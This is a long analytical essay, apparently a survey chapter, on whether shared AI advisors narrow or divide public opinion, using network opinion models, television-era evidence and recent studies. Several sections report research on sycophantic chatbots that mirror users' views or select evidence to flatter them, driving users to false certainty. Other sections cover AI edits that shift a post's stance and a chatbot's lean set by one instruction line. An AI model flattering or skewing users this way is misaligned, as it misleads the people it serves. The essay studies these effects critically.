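Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, blame the narrowing of opinion on the chatbot's single authoritative voice. They propose interfaces that show several personas with different views at once. The network model gives a reason to doubt this remedy. If everyone sees the same five personas and gives them equal weight, the personas have the same effect on opinion as one advisor who gives their average answer. Showing several personas keeps opinion diverse only if different personas persuade different people.

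### One person whom everyone can see

Psychologists and sociologists were studying how people react to a common source long before chatbots. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran the experiment most like the advisor model, reported in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They put people into groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They paid more for more accurate answers.

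Everyone first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of their contacts and could revise their own. In some groups, one randomly chosen person was in contact with all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. In other groups, everyone had four contacts. A control group could revise their answers but saw nobody else's.

In groups with a central person, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 42%, according to Becker's dissertation of the same title (2018). This means the variance fell by roughly two thirds. In the control groups, the standard deviation fell by only 3%, so having time to think again does not by itself explain the convergence.

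However, it fell by 43% in the groups where everyone had four contacts. The central person made answers more alike, but no more so than ordinary contacts did. This is consistent with the theory that a hub reduces diversity mainly by connecting groups that rarely talk, because the participants were strangers with no such groups to connect. The experiment also replaced people's contacts with a hub, whereas a chatbot's users still have their friends and colleagues.

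The participants behaved much as the DeGroot model assumes. More than 80% of their revisions fell between their previous answer and the answer they saw, including cases where they kept their previous answer. In those revisions, they gave the answer they saw an average weight of 37% the first time and 26% the second. Both weights are far higher than the reliance of 0.1 in the example, but people guessing the number of sweets in a jar have little reason to keep their first guess.

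The central person also moved the group's average, and chance determined whether it moved towards the truth or away from it. When that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the average fell by 43%. When it pulled the other way, the error rose by 19%. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that earlier experiments disagree about whether social influence generally makes groups more or less accurate.

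The experiment differs from consulting an AI advisor in three ways. Participants didn't know that the "average" they saw came from one person, while people who ask a chatbot know where the answer comes from and may trust it more or less for that reason. The central person saw the average of the other 39 answers and could adjust, so the group could influence the central person too. The task took twelve minutes and had correct answers, whereas opinions about who should pay for roads also involve interests and lasting convictions.

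### Broadcast television in the United States

Television is a precedent on a national scale. Most American households bought a set between the late 1940s and the late 1950s. In 1965, the average local market had only three stations, and the national networks showed much the same programming. Campante and Hojman (2013), in *Media and Polarization*, found that the arrival of television made members of the US House of Representatives less extreme.

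Campante and Hojman's 2010 working paper, also titled *Media and Polarization*, explains how they reached this result. The Second World War and a later freeze on new licences delayed television in many places, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. This let Campante and Hojman compare about 2,900 counties that got television at different times. They measured polarisation mainly by how far the voting record of a county's representative was from the average across all counties. Each additional year of television reduced that distance by 0.0056 on average, which adds up to about one standard deviation over two decades.

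Campante and Hojman use almost the same algebra as the advisor model for a county with a single media source. Each person moves a fraction of the way towards the source's position, so everyone's distance from the average shrinks by that fraction. Their measure also suits the theory because it concerns differences between communities, which a common source should reduce the most.

The effect was larger in sparsely populated counties than in densely populated ones, as the network model would predict if people in sparsely populated counties had less contact with the rest of the country. But the effect was also larger in counties with higher incomes and more education, which the model does not predict.

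In the 1930s, some American radio stations belonged to national networks and others were independent. Counties with more exposure to network stations had less extreme representatives, but exposure to independent stations had no clear link to how extreme representatives were. This suggests that the shared programmes mattered rather than the technology, although Campante and Hojman stress that the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. Network stations also tended to be far more powerful.

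The main weakness of the television evidence is that it measures politicians, not voters. Politicians may have moved towards the centre because voters' opinions had become more alike, or because television had persuaded more moderates to vote. Higher turnout among moderates would have given politicians a reason to moderate even if nobody's opinions had changed.

Campante and Hojman use turnout to tell these explanations apart. If television had mainly brought new moderates to the polls, turnout should have risen. They found that it fell, and concluded that television mostly worked by changing people's views. In the working paper, though, the fall in turnout is close to zero after they account for differences in population and education, so it is hard to rule out a mixture of the two effects.

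Television also differs from an AI system in that every viewer of a network programme saw the same broadcast, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. In many places, television displaced local radio and newspapers that had offered more variety. An AI system would have a similar effect only if people used it in place of sources that vary more than its answers do.

Even if AI systems reduced polarisation as fast as television did, it might be too early to see the effect. At that rate, polarisation would have fallen by only about a fifth of a standard deviation in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

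## The case that AI advisors leave opinion divided

Suppose a shopkeeper tells a chatbot that the congestion charge would ruin her and asks whether it is a bad idea, while a cyclist asks the same chatbot whether it is a good one. If both get the answer they hoped for, they hear different opinions from the same system. The advisor's answer cancels out of the formula for the spread of opinion only if everyone gets the same answer.

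### Advisors that return the user's own view

In the extreme case of mirroring, each user simply gets their own current opinion back. Users who give the advisor a share r of their weight are then giving that share to themselves and taking it from everyone else:

x(t+1) = (1 − r) W x(t) + r x(t) + e(t+1)

A pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue λ now keeps (1 − r)λ + r of its size each round, up from λ. In the population of 100 groups of 10, a reliance of 0.1 raises the eigenvalue for differences between groups from 0.98 to 0.982 and the spread from 3.40σ² to 3.68σ². At a reliance of 0.3, the spread is 4.55σ², and a gap between two groups takes 49 rounds to halve instead of 34.

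This kind of mirroring leaves people with less attention for one another and so prolongs differences that arise for other reasons, but doesn't itself push people apart.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* contains a similar result for personal assistants that pull each user towards a running average of the user's own past values. Once the user's values stop changing, the average catches up and the pull disappears, so the assistant affects how fast users' values change but not where they end up. If circumstances keep changing, users' values lag behind. With the default settings, the formula for a single user makes this lag twice as long as it would be without an assistant.

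But pure mirroring is an extreme assumption. Let m be how many points the advisor's answer moves when the user's opinion moves one point. An advisor with m = 0 gives everyone the same answer, and one with m = 1 returns each user's own view. If m is 0.5 and the advisor's neutral position is 5, a user at 3 gets the answer 4 and a user at 7 gets the answer 6. If m is above 1, the advisor exaggerates the user's distance from neutral, so with m = 1.1 the user at 7 gets 7.2.

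The eigenvalue becomes (1 − r)λ + rm. With 100 groups and a reliance of 0.1, the results are as follows:

| Advisor | Eigenvalue for differences between groups | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 3.40σ² |
| m = 0 (same answer for all) | 0.882 | 1.35σ² |
| m = 0.5 | 0.932 | 1.66σ² |
| m = 0.9 | 0.972 | 2.70σ² |
| m = 1 (user's own view) | 0.982 | 3.68σ² |
| m = 1.1 | 0.992 | 7.12σ² |

An advisor slows the fading of a disagreement only if m is greater than λ, which here means m above 0.98, an almost perfect mirror. An advisor with m = 0.9 still narrows the spread of opinion, because the tenth of its answer that is common to everyone is more than these groups would otherwise hear from one another. Mirroring can therefore be strong and easy to detect in a chatbot's answers without increasing the spread.

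Exaggeration has a much larger effect. If m is above 1.18, the gap between groups grows every round until opinions reach the ends of the scale. The case for lasting division is therefore much stronger if agreement makes people more extreme or more certain.

### When agreement counts as evidence

In the averaging model, people who hear their own opinion back have no reason to change it, but real users may treat the agreement as new evidence. Two theoretical papers from February 2026 show that even a perfectly rational person, one who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, can do this.

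In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who starts out believing there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe. In each round, the user says that vaccines are safe or that they are unsafe, with probabilities that match their current belief, and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. Each genuine piece of evidence has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports a genuine piece at random, while a mirroring chatbot reports whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if that evidence is false.

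The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies the user's odds on the answer it favours by 1.5. Twelve more replies on one side than the other are enough to make the user 99% certain. The users in the simulation all began with the same belief, but when every reply mirrored the user's view, half of them became certain of the truth within 100 rounds and the other half became certain of the opposite.

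Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of users who became certain of something false, but the number was still higher than with an impartial chatbot, because a chatbot can mislead by selecting which truths to report. Warning users about mirroring also helped, but they still did worse than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies mirrored them. At higher rates, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the replies.

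In a related result, Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that, in their model, a sycophantic chatbot tends to make each user more certain but leaves the average belief across many users unchanged. The user states a hypothesis, chosen in proportion to how much they believe it, and the chatbot produces an example that fits, which the user mistakes for independent evidence. Because the examples come from the user's own beliefs, they turn up exactly as often as the user expected, so they don't shift the average.

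Suppose every resident is 70% sure that the congestion charge would reduce traffic. After enough conversations of this kind, about 70% of them would be certain that it would, and about 30% would be certain that it wouldn't. The average belief would still be 70%, but residents who all agreed at the start would now be split. This would happen whether or not the charge worked.

Batista and Griffiths tested their idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 (all three numbers must be even) from further examples that a chatbot supplied over three rounds. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found the rule, yet confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When the examples were random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The experiment is good evidence that an unmodified chatbot can make people more confident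 without helping them learn. It doesn't show that people become more divided, because Batista and Griffiths didn't measure whether participants' guesses became more or less alike.

Both theories also leave out everyone except the user and the chatbot. A resident who becomes convinced that the charge will fail still has colleagues who disagree.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more optimistic model, in which users know how much a chatbot usually mirrors their views and allow for it. If a user knows that the chatbot always shades its answers one point in their favour, they can subtract the point and keep the information. Mirroring then widens the gap between people who lean in opposite directions only when it exceeds what users expect. This model differs from that of Chandra and colleagues largely in how well users know their advisor. The warned users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations are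 worse off because they have to work out from the chatbot's replies how far to trust it.

### Advisors tuned to a group

An advisor could also infer which group a user belongs to, from their language, location or politics, and give everyone in that group the group's average opinion. Differences between groups would then fade exactly as slowly as they do with a personal mirror, with an eigenvalue of 0.982 at a reliance of 0.1. In the example with 100 groups, the spread rises to 3.67σ², almost as much as with a personal mirror.

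The effect inside a group is the opposite. Suppose two suburban residents hold opinions of 1 and 5, and two residents of the centre hold 5 and 9. If they listen only to themselves and to an advisor tuned to their district's average opinion, with a reliance of 0.1, the suburban pair move to 1.2 and 4.8 and the central pair to 5.2 and 8.8. The gap between the district averages stays at 4, while the variance of all four opinions falls from 8 to 7.24. The suburban resident who started at 5 moves further from the centre's average.

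In the 100-group example, people already agree with their own group after one round, apart from differences caused by the latest pushes, so the advisor has little internal disagreement to remove. In a population with more disagreement within groups, a group-tuned advisor could reduce the overall spread while leaving the camps as far apart as before, and a researcher who measured only the spread would miss the remaining division.

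### Rival advisors

Mirroring and group tuning make existing differences fade more slowly. Rival advisors can create a lasting difference between camps that start out in full agreement.

Suppose the suburbs consult one AI system and the centre consults another, and the two systems give answers a fixed distance D apart. If g is the gap between the camps' average opinions, then, leaving out the random pushes,

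g(t+1) = (1 − r)λ g(t) + rD

The gap settles where each round's new difference replaces what has faded, which is at

g = rD / (1 − (1 − r)λ)

With r at 0.1 and λ at 0.98, the lasting gap between the camps is 85% of the distance between the advisors' answers. If one advisor's answer is 2 and the other's is 8, the camps settle at about 2.5 and 7.5. Camps that began at 3 and 7 would move further apart. Even with r at 0.01, the lasting gap would be 34% of the distance, because the camps have so little contact with each other.

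More contact between the camps would narrow the lasting gap considerably. If people gave 10% of their weight to the other camp instead of 1%, λ would be 0.8 and the gap would fall to 36%. The calculation also assumes that everyone follows their own camp's advisor. If a quarter of each camp used the other camp's advisor, the gap between the camp averages would halve.

In *Opinion fluctuations and persistent disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2011) modelled a population in which people meet at random and move part of the way towards the opinion of whoever they meet. A few "stubborn agents", such as political parties or media outlets, never change their opinions. If these agents disagree, the people they influence never reach consensus and keep changing their opinions.

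In the simplest example, two people stand in a line between a source fixed at 0 and another fixed at 1. Neither person's opinion ever settles, but over time the person next to the source at 0 averages 1/3 and the other averages 2/3. Acemoglu and colleagues show how to find these averages in any network. A random walk starts at a person, moves to one of their contacts at random, then to one of that contact's contacts, and so on until it reaches a source. The probability that the walk ends at a particular source is that source's weight in the person's average opinion.

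The same method works for the two camps if the chance of each step is proportional to the weight people give. A walk that starts in the suburbs has a 10% chance of reaching the suburban advisor at each step, but only about a 1% chance of crossing to the centre. It ends at the suburban advisor 92% of the time and at the rival advisor 8% of the time. Allowing for rounding, the difference is the 85% found above.

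Acemoglu and colleagues also identify networks in which the sources have nearly the same influence on almost everyone. This happens when a walk typically travels through the whole network long before it reaches a source. Rival AI advisors with many loyal users would have the opposite effect, because most walks would end before leaving the group of users where they started. Even where the sources influence everyone equally, people may disagree at any given moment, because their opinions can fluctuate independently around the same average.

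### Fixed convictions

Finally, opinion can stay divided even if the advisors are all the same. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people keep returning to their own convictions, and a shared advisor can only partly weaken this tendency.

With an advisor who gives everyone the same answer, the model becomes

x(t+1) = s[(1 − r) W x(t) + r a(t)] + (1 − s) u + e(t+1)

As before, u is the list of convictions and s is susceptibility. The advisor receives a share r of the weight open to influence, so when s is 0.5 and r is 0.1, it gets 5% of a person's total weight.

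Suppose the members of each group share a conviction, and convictions differ between groups with variance ξ². Leaving out the random pushes, let c be the lasting size of a pattern of disagreement in people's opinions, and let k be its size in their convictions. The pattern has to reproduce itself every round:

c = s(1 − r)λc + (1 − s)k

Solving for c and squaring gives the spread that comes from convictions:

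ξ²(1 − s)² / (1 − s(1 − r)λ)²

Without an advisor, this is ξ²(1 − s)²/(1 − sλ)². For groups with an eigenvalue of 0.98, the formula gives:

| Susceptibility s | No advisor | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99ξ² | 0.94ξ² | 0.86ξ² | 0.64ξ² |
| 0.5 | 0.96ξ² | 0.80ξ² | 0.58ξ² | 0.25ξ² |
| 0.9 | 0.72ξ² | 0.24ξ² | 0.07ξ² | 0.01ξ² |

At a susceptibility of 0.5, a reliance of 0.1 lowers the spread only from 0.96ξ² to 0.80ξ². If the suburbs' convictions are at 3 and the centre's at 7, the lasting gap between their opinions shrinks from 3.9 to 3.6. The spread does not fall below (1 − s)²ξ² even if people ignore everyone except the advisor (last column).

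The floor protects diversity only if people hold their convictions firmly. At a susceptibility of 0.9, a reliance of 0.1 removes two thirds of the spread. A shopkeeper's interest in passing traffic is probably a firm conviction, while a vague belief that such charges never work may not be. The model also assumes that convictions stay fixed. If years of advice changed them, the floor would fall.

These figures differ from the ones that Stern and Livan's formula for this model would give, because its denominator for the conviction term is 1 − s²λ² instead of (1 − sλ)². Their denominator would be right if people drew new convictions at random every round, since the variances of the separate draws would then add. But convictions in the Friedkin-Johnsen model stay fixed over time, as the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) also notes. A fixed conviction pulls in the same direction every round, so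 its effects add up to 1/(1 − sλ), and squaring that total gives the denominator (1 − sλ)².

For convictions that are independent from person to person, the corrected formula is

spread = (1/N) Σᵢ₌₂ᴺ [σ²/(1 − s²λᵢ²) + (1 − s)²ξ²/(1 − sλᵢ)²]

A simple case confirms the correction. If the members of a group talk only to each other and are all convinced that the right answer is 3, they will stay at 3, apart from noise. Differences between such isolated groups have an eigenvalue of 1 and should therefore persist in full. The corrected term gives ξ² for these differences, while the published term gives a third of that when s is 0.5. In the example with 100 groups, the published term would give 0.33ξ² instead of 0.96ξ².

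Stern and Livan's simulations didn't reveal the error. Their test rejected the predicted distribution in only 5% of cases, presumably because most eigenvalues of their random networks are close to zero, where the two formulas nearly agree. The error matters most for separate groups with shared convictions, which is the case that people worried about polarisation care about.

### If developers reduce mirroring

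One could reply that mirroring is a design fault that developers are trying to remove. Chandra and colleagues attribute mirroring to training on human feedback, because users often reward answers they find agreeable. Developers could change what the training rewards.

The commercial incentives are less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more mirroring over time. Participants in their experiment also rated a chatbot with extra mirroring as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. But Batista and Griffiths cite earlier research in which people rated agreeable answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The reply also requires mirroring to decline, which the absence of an upward trend does not show.

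If developers nevertheless stopped advisors from mirroring their users, the case that a shared advisor makes opinion more uniform would be stronger. In the 100-group example, replacing a perfect mirror with an advisor that gives everyone the same answer lowers the spread from 3.68σ² to 1.35σ², far below the 3.40σ² expected with no advisor.

But honest advice can vary from person to person. If the shopkeeper and the cyclist each ask how the charge would affect them, accurate answers will differ because their circumstances do. An advisor can therefore preserve some disagreement without flattering anyone.

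Less mirroring would also not prevent rival advisors from keeping opinion divided. Even if each of two systems gave all its users the same answer, their camps could stay apart if the two systems' answers differed and each camp stayed with its own system. If both camps consulted the same system, the lasting gap between them would depend mainly on how firmly they held their convictions.

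## The case that the average matters more than the spread

Suppose a referendum decides whether the city introduces the congestion charge. The result depends on how many residents lean towards the charge, not on how far apart their opinions are. People who hold the third view of a shared advisor therefore worry more about the average than about the spread.

The average matters for accuracy too. Suppose the five residents' numbers, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, are estimates of the percentage by which traffic would fall, and the true figure is 7. Their squared errors average 8, which is the squared error of the group's average (4) plus the spread (4). This relationship holds for any group. If an advisor halves everyone's distance from 5, the squared errors average 5, but the group's average is as wrong as before. If the advisor instead moves everyone up one point, the squared errors also average 5, but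 the group's average rises to 6, which is closer to the true figure. On a question of fact, then, less disagreement does no harm in itself, but moving the average away from the truth does.

### How far a constant lean moves opinion

In the simple advisor model, the value of the advisor's answer affects the average but not the spread. Each round, the average moves toward the answer by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the residents' reliance on the advisor. If the residents start at an average of 5 and the advisor always answers 9, the distance halves in about seven rounds at a reliance of 0.1 and in about 69 rounds at a reliance of 0.01. The average ends up at 9 in both cases, so a lower reliance only delays the outcome.

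When the two camps of 500 receive independent pushes, a reliance of 0.01 hardly changes their spread, but it eventually brings both camps to the advisor's position.

Fixed convictions stop the average part of the way. Let x̄ be the average opinion once opinions have settled, ū the average conviction and a the advisor's constant answer. When trust is symmetric and everyone is equally susceptible,

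x̄ = s[(1 − r)x̄ + ra] + (1 − s)ū

Solving for x̄ gives the share of the distance from ū to a that the average covers:

sr / (1 − s + sr)

| Susceptibility s | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 2% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 9% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 47% | 73% |

At a susceptibility of 0.5 and a reliance of 0.1, an advisor at 9 moves an average of 5 to about 5.4. If opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, this raises the share of residents above 5 from 50% to 57%, which adds about 70,000 supporters in a city of a million. If only 40% had been in favour initially, the same advisor would raise support to about 48%, and the charge would still lose.

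### Edits that change a post's stance

An AI system can also shift opinion when nobody has asked for its advice. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) act as an "Improve my post" button, a feature that LinkedIn offered for more than two years and dropped in 2026. They gave the models tweets on six topics, including abortion, feminism and climate change, and told them to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers together scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

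Edits from the different model families leaned in largely the same direction. Gemma 3 12B, for example, pushed posts in favour of five of the topics and against the sixth, atheism. A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated only moderately with its edits (0.41). The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts against it, so a test of a chatbot's stated politics could miss this kind of bias.

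These results cover only edits that stayed on the user's side of the question, since few people would publish the opposite of what they meant. Many edits switched sides. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that scored as favourable, but only 0.4% of the favourable posts into posts that scored as against it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Some switches were misreadings, as when a model turned a sarcastic tweet with a "climate change hoax" hashtag into a sincere call for climate action.

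The scores only approximate the strength of an opinion, because they measure how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side. For example, one tweet scored 0.23 on atheism because its writer worried about becoming a vicar.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from human participants. The British participants disliked the idea that AI help might distort their political opinions, but they accepted distorted text and passed up chances to correct it. Most users would therefore probably accept a slight lean in AI-written text. However, the distortion that stood out in this study was that AI help made writers seem more opinionated. If that happens equally on both sides, opinions look further apart and the average need not change.

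### The invisible neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues put such edits into the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so that people respond to their contacts' posts as the AI has edited them. In the simplest version, the AI keeps a share m of each post's distance from its own neutral point, ν. A post by someone at x then reads as

mx + (1 − m)ν

Readers would see the same thing on average if they gave a weight of 1 − m to one extra neighbour, the "invisible neighbor", who always held the opinion ν. The average follows the same equation as for a shared advisor with a reliance of 1 − m.

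Suppose the residents' convictions average 4, the AI's neutral point is 9 and m is 0.8. At first, the edited posts read as 5 on average, so the one-off bias is 1 point. People then move towards what they have read and write new posts from their new positions, and the AI shifts those posts as well. If everyone gives their own conviction a weight of 0.3 (their stubbornness, which makes s equal to 0.7), the total shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

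s / (1 − sm) = 0.7 / 0.44 ≈ 1.6

The average settles at about 5.6, and a city that was against the charge is now in favour.

The network does not always amplify the bias. At a stubbornness of 0.5, the amplification factor is 0.83, so the lasting shift is smaller than the one-off bias. The factor is largest when the AI edits most lightly, because more of each post is preserved and the effect passes through more people. With m at 0.98, the factor is 2.2, but it multiplies a bias of only 0.1 points.

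The same edits also narrow the spread. In this example, the spread that comes from convictions falls from 0.91ξ² to 0.44ξ² for groups with an eigenvalue of 0.98. Since both the average and the spread change, the case for watching the average has to rest on the outcomes that depend on it, such as the result of a vote.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a part of the real Twitter network with about 80,000 users and 1.8 million connections. They took the shape of the edits from their experiment with Gemma 3 12B and let only some users adopt the tool. Average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias when 60% of users had adopted the tool. Results on Facebook and Google Plus networks were similar. The shift was greatest when convictions were almost evenly balanced and the AI leaned towards the minority.

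The factor of 8.9 is the highest result from many combinations of assumptions. In the linear formula, a factor that high would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. Only the network was real, and the researchers drew convictions at random, without regard to who followed whom. Nobody has measured whether edited posts move opinion on a platform in this way.

### One line in Grok's instructions

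If an AI system's lean comes from its training data, the platform may not have chosen it. In one case, the lean of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a more specific cause. Grok powers the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which has published the instructions behind it. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran those instructions five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, then used another language model to classify the 1,170 claims that resulted.

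For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. One guideline was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". With that guideline removed, neither the gap in support nor the gap in opposition was statistically significant. A platform can therefore change the lean of its explanations by editing one sentence, and readers would see no sign of the edit unless the platform published its instructions.

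The audit covers one topic and 78 posts from 2016, and it didn't measure readers' opinions. It also shows some mirroring, since Grok supported posts on both sides more often than it opposed them. An advisor like this could keep two camps apart and still shift the average opinion across both.

### An advisor that learns from the public

So far we have assumed that the advisor's position comes from outside the population. In practice, developers train AI systems on what people write and how they rate answers, so public opinion also influences the advisor.

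This feedback removes the shift in the simplest case, where the advisor always answers with the public's current average. Setting a = x̄ in the equation with fixed convictions gives x̄ = ū, so the average stays where people's convictions put it. The spread still falls as much as with any other shared advisor. A perfectly representative advisor would therefore narrow opinion without moving its average, which is the opposite of what supporters of the third view fear. An advisor that learns from the public does harm only if it learns from some people more than others, or treats what people tell it as better evidence than it is.

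*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines the first problem. Each person starts with an independent, equally reliable estimate of some fact, and people then average their opinions as in the DeGroot model. The best possible conclusion is the simple average of the starting estimates. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the consensus people reach.

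Suppose the suburbs have twice as many residents as the centre, and two people from the same district are five times as likely to be in contact as two people from different districts, a ratio called the network's homophily. A suburban resident then gives 10/11 of their weight to the suburbs and 1/11 to the centre, while a central resident gives 5/7 to the centre and 2/7 to the suburbs. The suburbs' starting estimates end up with 22/29, or 76%, of the influence. An efficient average would give them 67%, their share of the population, so the majority has too much influence even though nobody is stubborn or dishonest.

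The example now adds an AI advisor that learns from both districts. Its training weight on the suburbs is the share of its learning that comes from them. In the table, everyone has a reliance of 0.1, and each new answer from the advisor is 90% its old answer and 10% what the public currently thinks. The suburbs' initial estimates of the fall in traffic average 5% and the centre's average 20%, so the efficient estimate is 10%.

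| Training weight on the suburbs | Suburbs' influence | Consensus estimate | Learning gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 76% | 8.6% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 55% | 11.7% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 61% | 10.8% | 0.8 |
| 67% | 71% | 9.4% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 78% | 8.3% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 84% | 7.4% | 2.6 |

An advisor that learns from each district in proportion to its population cuts the gap by more than half. One that learns too much from the suburbs widens the gap, and so does one that overcorrects towards the centre.

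Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when both groups rely on the advisor equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, putting more than 80% of the training weight on the majority makes learning worse at every level of homophily. The threshold is 80% because that is the most influence segregation alone could give this majority. At a homophily of 5, learning gets worse above 76%, which is the majority's influence without an advisor. Such heavy weighting is a realistic danger if one group writes much more of the text that developers collect.

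### Updating speed

The same training weights can help or harm depending on how quickly the advisor updates. Suppose the advisor gives the suburbs their fair weight of 67%, but central residents rely on it much more than suburban residents do (0.3 versus 0.01). If each new answer keeps 90% of the previous one, the suburbs' influence falls from 76% to 74%, slightly closer to their fair share. If each answer keeps only 10%, their influence rises from 76% to 78%.

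The slow advisor still reflects much of what people thought before they influenced one another. The fast one follows current opinion, which already gives the suburbs too much weight, and passes it on to the centre.

Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that would improve learning at every level of homophily within a range, however much each group relies on the advisor. Such weights exist when the advisor updates below a certain speed, but there are almost none above it. This is a demanding test, since it includes cities where one group ignores the advisor and the other listens to almost nothing else. A developer who knew the network and how much each group relied on the advisor could find weights that help, whatever the updating speed. The theorem therefore does not show that fast advisors usually do harm.

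### Local and global advisors

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global advisor with several local ones. Suppose suburban residents know about commuting first-hand and central residents know about shopping first-hand. A local advisor on commuting learns only from the suburbs, and one on shopping learns only from the centre. Each district relies more on the advisor that learns from it. In their model, these two advisors improve learning on both topics, but replacing them with a single global advisor makes learning worse on at least one.

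The reason is that the global advisor uses the same training weights for both topics, so giving the suburbs more weight helps with commuting but hurts with shopping. A developer could avoid this by having one AI system give more weight to local sources on local questions. The result supports specialised learning, which doesn't have to involve separate companies or chatbots.

In every version of the model with one shared topic, beliefs reach a consensus with or without the advisor, as they usually do in a DeGroot model without noise. The model therefore cannot show that AI makes opinion uniform. It shows only where the consensus ends up and how far it is from the belief that would make the best use of what people knew.

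### When old opinions return as new evidence

The second problem arises if people mistake the advisor's answer for independent evidence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), users keep measuring some quantity themselves and also consult an AI that combines everyone's beliefs. They don't realise that its answer already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence again.

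How much this matters depends on the number of users multiplied by the trust the AI gives each user and the trust each user gives the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value. If the product is above 1, old evidence gains weight each time it goes around the loop, and the early chance errors in it outweigh all later measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users then become confident in a false value. If the product is 1 or less, they reach the truth. With 100 users, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction puts the product above 1.

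With a million users, the required trust would be only 0.001. But if the AI treated the whole public as one source, it would give each user a millionth of its trust, and the product would exceed 1 only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each member of a large group less, so the danger does not simply grow with the number of users.

An analysis of real conversations with GPT models found that the variety of concepts in users' messages fell after some new versions came out and stayed lower, but rose in other cases. What people type to a chatbot depends on what they use it for, so this is weak evidence about their beliefs.

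*Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) studies a related loop, in which platforms' predictions of people's beliefs influence those beliefs. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* describes such loops as a main cause of unexplained homogenisation in networks, but leaves open what happens when people use several competing platforms.

When platforms compete, user feedback can push their models apart instead. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one copy on 90% Democratic preferences and the other on 90% Republican ones. On new questions that divide the parties, the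 two copies gave different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the model family. For a smaller model, the rate was 32% with this partisan feedback and 4% when both copies learned from the general population.

The 90–10 split was a deliberate stress test, and the models were much smaller than leading chatbots. Still, the experiment complicates the advice to keep advisors local. Local learning helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model because each group knows something the other doesn't. If the groups mainly have different preferences, separate learning gives each group an advisor that leans toward its preferences, and the public average doesn't show that the two groups' averages are moving apart.

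### The value of disagreement

People who value diversity can accept all this and still object to making the average the main concern. Whether drivers or taxpayers should pay for the roads has no true answer, so there is no error to measure. If a million residents adopted the same idea of fairness because they had asked the same source, something would be lost even if the average stayed the same. Few people would be left to argue for the alternatives, and later residents might never hear them.

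On questions of fact, disagreement can also reduce the risk that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose 100 cities each ask an AI system whether a congestion charge would work, and any one system has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the cities use 100 independent systems, about ten will make the mistake, and they can learn from the other ninety. If they all use the same system, the expected number of mistaken cities is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 are wrong and have no city with a better result to learn from.

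This argument is stronger than the earlier calculation about squared errors, which considered opinions at a single moment and ignored what people could later learn from one another. However, it does not make the spread a good measure of safety. Two camps that each follow one newspaper may be far apart and still have only two independent sources between them, while a population with a smaller spread may have thousands.

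## Where the network model fails to describe an AI advisor

The calculations behind all three views treat an AI advisor as one more contact for people who average what they hear. But an AI system influences its users far more than any one of them influences it, it may replace a newspaper or a friend, and it usually answers only when someone asks. Some of these differences only complicate the prediction that a shared advisor narrows opinion, while others weaken or even reverse it.

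### One-way influence

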